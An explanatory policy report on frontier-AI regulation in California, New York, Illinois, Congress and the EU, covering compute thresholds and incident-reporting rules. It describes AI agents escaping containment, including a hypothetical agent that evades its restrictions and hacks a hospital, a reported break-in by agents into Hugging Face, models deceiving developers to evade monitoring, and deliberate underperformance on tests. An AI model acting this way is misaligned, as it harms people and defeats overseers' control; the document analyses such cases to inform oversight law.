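New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted something closer to SB 53. She signed the act in December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and reduce the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

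New York's law differs in part from California's. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had called too short in 2024, and added an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Hochul publicly negotiated the changes. Rebecca Kern, a reporter at The Capitol Forum, said that Anthropic and OpenAI had also helped shape the New York and Illinois legislation before it passed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

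Both companies took part in the negotiations over Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and requires annual independent audits from 2028. California legislators had considered requiring audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement to satisfy industry critics. The two companies' involvement in Illinois evidently did not keep audits out of the law, though it does not prove that they wanted them.

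### Why a developer might support a rule

Anthropic's support for regulation partly reflects concern about the risks. In 2024 it predicted that serious misuse might be possible within one to three years, and it asked for a liability rule that would have applied to itself. It also didn't join Google and Meta in opposing SB 1047, as a company that only wanted to avoid regulation could have done.

But the rules Anthropic favoured would also cost it fairly little, because it already had a safety framework. It described the cost as reasonable for any company that could afford to train such a model. It complained to Newsom that some developers still had no framework and that others were vague about theirs. A legal duty would make those competitors spend money on something Anthropic was already doing.

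Trade groups had a broader suspicion that strict rules protect big companies from small ones. The Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* argued that the bill would give the largest companies an unfair advantage over start-ups. The essay *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* replied that OpenAI, which would supposedly benefit, was fighting the bill. The suspicion is even less convincing for SB 53, because start-ups with revenue below $500 million are exempt from most of its duties.

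The same essay asked whether OpenAI would have supported an identical federal law, or whether its preference for national rules was an excuse. OpenAI's later conduct suggests that it did prefer national rules but was flexible about how they came about. In July 2026 Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, praised "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws that become a national standard before Congress acts. Kern expected a federal bill based on those laws to meet less industry resistance, because the companies had already helped write the requirements.

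### The House bills

On 4 June 2026, after Congress had twice failed to override state AI laws, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the 269-page text would have required large developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models.

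Unions and consumer groups immediately attacked the draft bill's preemption, meaning its power as federal law to override state law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that a House Democratic commission also rejected the draft. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. That could mean supporters of those state laws lose them.

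The sponsors then split the package into smaller bills. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan as a cosponsor. It would require transparency, incident reports and outside reviews, and let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. It would also stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

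### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a rival bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

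Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. No other agency or official could suspend a model. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

Safety advocates were angry that a company known for its warnings about AI wanted to replace state laws while limiting federal enforcement. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, called the bill "astonishingly bad". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accused the company of worrying more about enforcement against itself than about weak enforcement overall. He also objected to the timing, because a Republican Congress was more likely than the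 next one to accept preemption.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, gave a more mixed assessment. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and thought it gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act did. But the draft gave officials almost no power to write further rules, and weaker emergency powers. Bullock suggested that a safety-minded company might want such limits because a president could easily abuse those powers against a developer he disliked. Anthropic had recently faced this danger when the Commerce Department imposed the June export controls without going to court. The limits would also protect Anthropic from justified intervention.

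Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's published policy ideas into legal language at policymakers' request, and did not include everything the company wanted. He said that preemption should be narrow and come only with a very strong federal standard. He promised to revise the text so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz, who reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that this was an improvement but denied that the draft had offered a strong standard.

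### Where the bills stand in December 2026

| Proposal | Outside checks | Effect on state laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Licensed auditors, every six months | Three-year freeze on rules about building models | Split into separate bills; 11 cleared a House committee in July |
| FRONTIER Act | Reviews by independent verification organisations | No new state duties in three areas; a planned revision would let stricter laws stand | Not enacted; Trahan is rewriting it |
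| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Overrides state rules in the same three areas | Discussion text, with revisions promised |

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a combined package ready for a vote in December. Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have also drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

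Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Their victory weakened the case for a quick compromise. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision of the FRONTIER Act that would set a minimum standard, let states enforce stricter laws, and allow federal officials to order developers to fix inadequate safeguards. She has not yet released the full text.

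That revision would give companies less of what they wanted from a federal law. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said the real question was whether the country would have "a harmonized national approach". His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions, and most of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

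On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposed even a temporary freeze on state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under the new Democratic majority.

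## How a security concern becomes a legal trigger

California legislators wrote SB 53 to address catastrophic risks, but a developer has to count training operations and check its revenue to tell whether the law applies to its next model. Governments usually turn a security concern into a legal trigger in four steps. They describe a threat, find a legal power to act on it, choose a measurable criterion that identifies the worrying models, and attach a duty to those models.

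### Biological weapons in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) took the risk of biological weapons through all four steps in a few pages. It described the threat by defining "dual-use foundation models" as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. One such task was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use CBRN weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

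The order relied on the Defense Production Act for its legal authority. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War. The order directed the Commerce Secretary to use it to collect information from developers.

The definition could not serve as a trigger by itself, because nobody knows how much a model would help a novice until someone has built and tested it. The order therefore set provisional compute thresholds of 10^26 operations for any model and 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because specialised biology models are much smaller than general ones but might still help someone design a pathogen.

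Developers above a threshold had to report on their training plans, their security, and their safety tests, including any on biological weapons. They did not need permission to release anything. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump rescinded the order.

The legal trigger left out much of the original security concern. A model trained on ordinary text with 10^25 operations could have been excellent at teaching virology without triggering the duty, while a larger model with no knowledge of biology would have triggered it.

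Trump's Order 14409 addresses a threat (cyberattack) and includes a capability threshold, but it imposes no duty on developers. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) writes that the order rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

### How companies framed the issue

Developers helped make national security the main justification for federal rules on frontier models. In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain and received more than 8,000 replies (Lima-Strong, 2025, *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy*).

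In its reply of 6 March, Anthropic (2025) urged the government to build the capacity to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, for national security risks. Anthropic reported that in its own tests, its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development. It said it had validated this finding in voluntary exercises with the US and UK institutes. The company had also tested R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. R1 answered most questions about biological weapons even when they were openly malicious, though Anthropic conceded that the model itself did not have dangerous capabilities. Anthropic wrote that if there was evidence of critical national security risks, the government should require developers to test for them.

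Anthropic used the same framing for requests that would help its business. It asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and AI tools for federal employees wherever they process text, images, audio or video.

In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". It agreed that the government should be able to test frontier models for CBRN and cyber dangers, where the government has unique expertise, but wanted the evaluations to be voluntary. It also argued that technical standards often work better than legal thresholds because they keep pace with the technology. Google proposed "home government" testing, in which a developer's own government would assess a model once and other countries would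 accept the result.

Google also used national security to argue against state laws. It called frontier models a federal matter and asked the administration to support preemption. According to *What AI companies want from Trump*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, OpenAI offered to work voluntarily with federal testers in return for protection from state laws on frontier model security.

Biden's order had used this framing before the companies did. The companies had reason to think it would appeal to an administration with little interest in AI safety. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon defended his company's submission by saying that it was tailoring its message to its audience.

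The administration published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission, but still asked for strict export controls and transparency standards. The plan supported safety testing and wider federal use of AI, but Google had also asked for both, so the overlap doesn't show whose submission influenced the plan.

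When officials treat a model as a security matter, they have a reason to test it but also to keep the results secret. Google warned that mandatory disclosures could show adversaries how to get around a model's safeguards.

### Four legal powers

The Defense Production Act is strongest as a tool for gathering information. Section 705 lets the president collect information that is "necessary or appropriate" for administering the act, which defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) explains that the government had mostly used this section for one-off surveys of an industry, including a survey of AI in 1994. Critics such as the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that Biden was using an emergency law in peacetime.

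Bullock thought the critics had a weak legal case. He also thought a lawsuit was unlikely, because it would probably have to come from a developer and none objected to the basic idea. Anthropic asked only for changes such as reporting twice a year instead of quarterly and having more time to answer questions. The companies' cooperation thus kept a debatable use of the act from being tested in court.

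The government needs more legal power to vet a model than to collect information about it. A month before Trump signed Order 14409, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the Defense Production Act gives the president no clear authority to make a company submit a model for examination. Title I of the act does let the president compel companies to accept defence contracts. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Lawfare judged that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which it called an "enormous escalation" from Biden's requests for information. Congress also has to keep renewing the act, and the extension then in force ran only through September 2026.

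Export control law can stop a company from supplying a product. The Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular item, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. That letter required a licence before any foreign national, even one inside the United States, could access the models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The government never published the letter in the Federal Register, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

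The law probably does not allow this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" the technology. Someone who types a question and reads the reply never sees the model's weights or source code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Officials could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, but the rules on sharing technology inside the country exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

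A control on the weights themselves would be easier to defend, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created one. A lawsuit filed on 23 June 2026 challenges the letter to Anthropic. Fable 5 returned to the market eight days later, so a court may never have to decide the question. Export controls also do little about an open-weight model once its developer has published the weights.

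The EU has no general power to legislate on national security, which its treaties leave to member states. Lawmakers based the AI Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules that help the single market work. Article 114 lets the EU impose far more than reporting duties, including fines and restrictions on a model, but the drafters had to connect the danger to the market. The act therefore defines systemic risk by its significant impact on the EU market. The definition, reproduced in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, counts harm to public health and security as one source of that impact.

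Opponents can argue in court that a measure does not really serve the market. Germany won such a case in 2000, when the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive on tobacco advertising. A challenge to the whole AI Act looks harder, since separate national AI laws would complicate trade. A developer would have a better chance contesting a decision about its own model.

American states can pass laws to protect their residents' health and safety without needing a special grant of power. They can require reports and audits, and New York's legislature originally voted to ban some releases. The main weakness of state laws is that Congress can override them. Companies can also argue in court that a state law unduly burdens trade between states or forces them to speak.

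Federal rules could also face free speech objections. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. In the 1990s the creator of an encryption program persuaded a federal district court that his software counted as speech, though the case set no binding precedent. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a government approval system for new models if Congress clearly authorises it. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) likewise concluded that comprehensive tracking and licensing would almost certainly need new legislation.

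### Estimating training compute

Whatever power lawmakers use, they need a way to tell which models it covers. Most have chosen training compute, which anyone can estimate with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For every token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to make a prediction. It then performs about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the weights.

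Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations. The EU would presume that this model poses systemic risk because its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The model would fall well below the 10^26 threshold in American state laws. To reach that threshold with the same data, the developer would need about 1.1 trillion parameters.

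The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes one of the worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its estimated compute is 7.5 × 10^22 operations, just below that figure. The model would have exceeded the 10^22 figure in the consultation draft, which Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares with the final version.

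Regulators can also estimate a model's computation from the hardware it used. Another example in the guidelines is a model that took 370,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, or 6.5 × 10^23 operations. That is about 490 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly half its theoretical maximum.

The formula covers only the main training run. Developers also use a lot of compute for later training, particularly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. SB 53 counts this compute toward the threshold, but an outsider who knows only the number of parameters and tokens will miss it. Outsiders can also overestimate compute by counting all of a model's parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, and the calculation should include only those.

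Models can also solve harder problems after release by reasoning for longer. That computation isn't training, so it doesn't count toward the threshold, even though a user who pays for more of it may get a more dangerous tool.

Distillation creates a bigger gap. Training a student model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens written by a stronger model would take about 4.8 × 10^22 operations, less than a two-hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The student might still acquire many of the stronger model's skills.

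Specialised models can be dangerous even when trained with far less computation than a chatbot. The AI governance writer Luiza Jarovsky, quoted by PPC Land, points out that under the EU guidelines a model trained for a narrow task can fall outside the general-purpose rules even if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. A model that only designs proteins might therefore be exempt. Biden's separate threshold for biological data was an attempt to cover such models.

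### Compute, revenue and capability thresholds

Lawmakers can use a company's revenue or a model's measured abilities instead of compute, or combine them.

| Threshold | Cost of applying it | Ease of evasion | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Low, because developers already track it | Fairly easy through distillation or by stopping just short of the limit | High, because a developer can calculate it before training |
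| Revenue | Very low, because accounts already show it | Possible by putting a model in a separate company, unless the law counts affiliates together | High, though a growing company may cross the line mid-year |
| Capability | High, because experts must design and repeat tests | Harder, but a developer can test weakly or train a model to do badly | Low, because results come only after training |

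Revenue is the weakest guide to danger, because a start-up with rich investors and no sales could build a model as capable as a large company's. Lawmakers use revenue mainly to decide who can afford to comply, which is why SB 53 combines it with compute. A revenue threshold also favours developers who publish their weights for free.

Compute is a better guide, but it becomes less reliable as developers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". The EU allows for this by letting the Commission use other grounds to designate models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, though this makes the rule somewhat less predictable.

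Capability is closest to what officials fear, but it is also the hardest trigger to plan around, as Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview showed. China's draft export controls would use leaderboard rank as a simple, public measure of capability. According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, they would cover models that rank in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards, as well as models that reach 10^26 operations or two trillion parameters. But a model's rank depends on its rivals, and a developer might avoid the list by not submitting its model.

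### Publishing the threshold but not the test

The United States has a capability threshold that only a small group can read. De Mooy argues that this secrecy is unnecessary. She points out that for decades American export rules published the encryption key lengths that required government review, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. She wants officials to likewise publish the level of automated hacking ability that triggers a review of an AI system, and keep the test itself secret.

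The precedent shows that a government can publish a threshold while keeping its methods secret. A longer key gives an attacker more combinations to try, so key length was a rough measure of how hard a code was to break. The government could set the threshold as a number of bits without revealing which codes it could break.

But an exporter could read the key length from its own design, while a model's measured hacking ability depends on how it is tested. Even Mythos Preview finished UK AISI's simulated network attack in only some of its attempts. If the public threshold were "can complete a multi-step network attack", a developer wouldn't know how many successes were enough. Officials would also have to publish the required success rate, the number of attempts and the computing budget. Even then, a developer could only estimate its result on the secret test by building a similar one.

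A public threshold also encourages companies to design products that fall just below it. In its submission to the Action Plan, Anthropic complained about Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market that export limits didn't cover in early 2025. The H20 was worse than Nvidia's H100 for initial training but very good at running models, so the limits didn't cover an important use. A developer might similarly weaken a model's hacking skills to avoid review. That would be good for the government if the model became less dangerous, but bad if the developer had only trained it to fail a familiar test. Keeping the test questions secret protects against the second outcome, even if the threshold is public.

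A developer can already ask officials whether its model qualifies under Order 14409, but its customers and competitors learn nothing from the answer. De Mooy also suggests a public compute or capability screen, so that developers would know in advance whether to expect the classified test. A compute screen would be almost as predictable as a rule based on key length, but a distilled model could fall below the threshold without anyone testing its capabilities.

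## What developers must report, to whom and when

Most current rules for frontier models require developers to disclose information rather than ask for permission. A developer may have to file up to four kinds of report, and officials can use each for a different purpose.

A company files a notice to tell the government that it is training a powerful model or has finished one. Officials learn little about the model from the notice, but they gain time to prepare tests and questions. A safety framework sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities in general, so that others can hold it to those commitments. A model report covers one model's risks and test results, which officials need to challenge its release. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, so the government can protect people still in danger and warn other developers.

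### From promises to legal duties

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test new models for security risks before release, to share information about dangers with governments and each other, and to publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do. The commitments set no deadlines, and no agency had the job of collecting the reports.

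Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was supposed to name the thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 companies had published frameworks after the Seoul summit.

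California then made the practice compulsory for the largest developers. The findings at the start of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) state that the major companies have already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some developers' reporting is inconsistent and insufficient. New York's legislators copied the passage almost word for word.

The promise to publish a framework thus became a legal duty in California, where a large developer that ignores its own framework now breaks the law. SB 53 did not make the promise to stop a duty. It requires a developer to describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but the description doesn't have to include any result that would block the release. The EU code is closer to the Seoul text, because it requires a signatory that judges a model's risks unacceptable to add safeguards and reassess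 the model.

Companies have since begun rewriting their policies to fit the laws. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

### The federal rule that Commerce never finished

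President Biden's Executive Order 14110 came between the two sets of commitments, and it asked for more advance notice than any American law does now. Section 4.2 of the White House order applied to companies that were developing a dual-use foundation model or had shown that they intended to. They had to keep the government informed about three matters:

- their training activities, current and planned, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
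- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company secured them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities.

NIST was supposed to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. This interim clause covered only tests a company had chosen to run, so a company that hadn't tested for a danger had no results to report.

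The order also required anyone who acquired a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, with fast enough connections between its machines, to report its location and total computing power. At its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would reach the order's threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Real training runs are less efficient and would take longer. Officials could still have used a list of clusters to identify who was able to train a covered model and check whether they had reported one.

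In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made reporting under the clause quarterly. Companies would have reported any training run or computing cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent them questions about red-team results, the security of model weights and related matters, and they would have had 30 days to answer.

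Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly. This would have saved some work but made the reports much less useful. A developer can finish and release a model within six months, so officials would have relied heavily on the accuracy of its plans.

Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and no federal rule now requires a developer to tell the government that it is training a frontier model. But Illinois, California and New York all use the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

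### The EU's sequence of reports

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model reaches 10^25 operations, or after the developer learns that it will.

Companies that signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* have a second deadline after the notice. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) gives them four weeks from the notice to confirm a safety framework, which must also be ready at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. They must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

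The framework must include information that companies rarely volunteer, such as when the company expects to have a model riskier than any it has built so far, and whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence over its decision to go ahead with a model. The company must reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident or near miss suggests that its models' risks are no longer acceptable.

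Before releasing a model, signatories also send the AI Office a report on the model itself that covers the risks they identified, their analysis and their safeguards, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The act requires developers to report incidents "without undue delay", and the code adds specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days to report a death. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists a 15-day deadline for serious harm to health, property or the environment and for violations of fundamental rights. All of these periods start when the company learns that its model was involved.

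The code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal compares this to European data protection law, under which a company that reports a data breach doesn't automatically face a penalty. But act legal doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. The American state laws contain no such statement.

### The three state laws

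The laws of California, New York and Illinois share most of their definitions and much of their text. None requires developers to give notice of a particular model, but New York and Illinois require large developers to register. Under the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which lists its contacts and largest owners. A privately held company must name anyone who owns at least 5% of it, while a publicly traded one must name only those who own at least half. Even with every large developer registered, New York could learn of a new model on the same day as the public.

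Illinois's duty to report incidents starts on 1 January 2027. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, only the framework and the audits start in 2028. The section on incidents has no date of its own, so it takes effect with the rest of the act. National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* instead dates the duty to 2028.

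| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Trigger | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Over 10^26 FLOP; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California | As in California |
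| Notice | Each model, within two weeks of reaching the threshold | None | Developer's identity and largest owners, every two years | Developer's identity and largest owners, every year |
| Safety framework | To the AI Office within five business days of confirmation | Published; changes explained within 30 days | As in California | As in California |
| Model report | To the AI Office before release | Published by the day of release | As in California | As in California, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
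| Incident deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Who receives incident reports | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
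| Publicity | Mostly confidential; summaries published where needed to reduce risk | Frameworks and model reports public; incident reports confidential | As in California | As in California, plus redacted audit reports |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

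The code's deadlines apply only to companies that signed it. Meta, which refused to sign, still has to report "without undue delay" under the act, and would have to defend its own interpretation of that phrase.

A smaller company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must also publish a basic model report and report incidents in all three states, but the penalty clauses mention only large developers. So a start-up with revenue below $500 million that concealed an incident would break the law without facing any of the fines in the table.

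The state fines are also small for the companies that would pay them. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could owe up to $1.5 billion under the EU's 3% rule, but only up to $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. Bad publicity and lawsuits probably matter more to such a company than the state fine.

### An invented incident

Suppose a large American developer sells a model in the EU and in all three states, and has signed the EU code. Its staff also use the model internally as an agent. The agent gets around its restrictions, breaks into the network of a hospital in Lyon and corrupts some prescription records. A patient receives the wrong dose and becomes seriously ill. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the developer's staff learn of the injury and see in their logs that the model caused it.

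Under the state laws, this is a loss of control that caused bodily injury. None of the three definitions requires the harm to happen in the state.

| Deadline | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | If other patients are still in imminent danger, inform a suitable authority, such as the police (all three states) |
| Wednesday 3 March | Report to the AI Office, if the disruption to the hospital is serious and irreversible |
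| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Report to New York's new office, and to Illinois's emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Saturday 6 March | Report to the AI Office, if the break-in is a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Tuesday 16 March | Report to California's Office of Emergency Services; last date for the AI Office, if only the harm to the patient counts |

If the patient had died, the EU deadline would have been 11 March. The deadline depends on how the company classifies the event in the first hours, when it has the least information. For example, a hospital that restores its records from a backup has suffered a serious disruption, but perhaps not an irreversible one. A cautious company would report by Wednesday and correct the details later.

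The states' reporting deadlines also run from different points. California's runs from when the developer discovers the incident, but SB 53 doesn't define discovery. New York's and Illinois's run from when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a developer can't gain time by delaying its conclusion.

California and New York require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Illinois requires nearly the same information. The developer may amend its report but doesn't have to. Under the EU code, a company reports the chain of events and the cause, then provides updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The state forms suit an emergency, when staff have little time to write, but they are much less useful to an engineer at another company who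 wants to prevent the same failure.

### The gap after the Hugging Face breach

If the agent had stolen the hospital's files without hurting anyone, the EU's five-day deadline could still apply, but the states would probably receive no report.

The state laws recognise four types of critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. The third type is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. No physical harm is required, but the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

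When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, only California's law was in force. Axios reported that the laws states had passed did not cover the break-in. The clause on deception comes closest to covering it, but a company could dispute whether its agents had deceived it and whether the danger had materially increased.

According to Axios's sources, the final version of the federal framework for reviewing models contains no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that advanced models cause before their release. Officials did not let the companies scan or photograph the document at the August meeting, so the companies are essentially working from memory. Congress has not decided what counts as an incident, how long an investigation should take or who should conduct it. The White House task force on AI is preparing reporting protocols, which could settle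 some of these questions for federal agencies and the companies that cooperate with them.

Confidential reports to officials and public reports serve different needs. An official who learns of a break-in within hours can help the victim and keep the method from criminals. But companies that run similar agents, or that might be attacked next, need to be told about the break-in to protect themselves. Requiring a confidential report within a short deadline, and a public one after the victim has fixed the flaw, would meet both needs. Software companies already handle security flaws in much the same way.

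In August, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI called companies' voluntary reports insufficient. He wanted mandatory incident reports, the ability to investigate serious cases and more information about how companies use models internally (LawAI, 2026). The new state laws only partly meet his demand for mandatory reports and don't meet the other two. State agencies receive reports and may pass them on, but the laws give them no specific power to inspect a developer's systems after an incident.

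### What the published frameworks commit companies to

A developer can now be fined for breaking its own framework, so the framework's exact wording matters. In a study at the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

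The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from, and the researchers accept that a young field will fall short. They also scored companies' written commitments, which may be better or worse than what their staff do, and checked whether each commitment was present rather than how good it was. But a framework that combined the strongest practices among the 12 would score 54%, three times the median, so technical limits alone don't explain the low scores.

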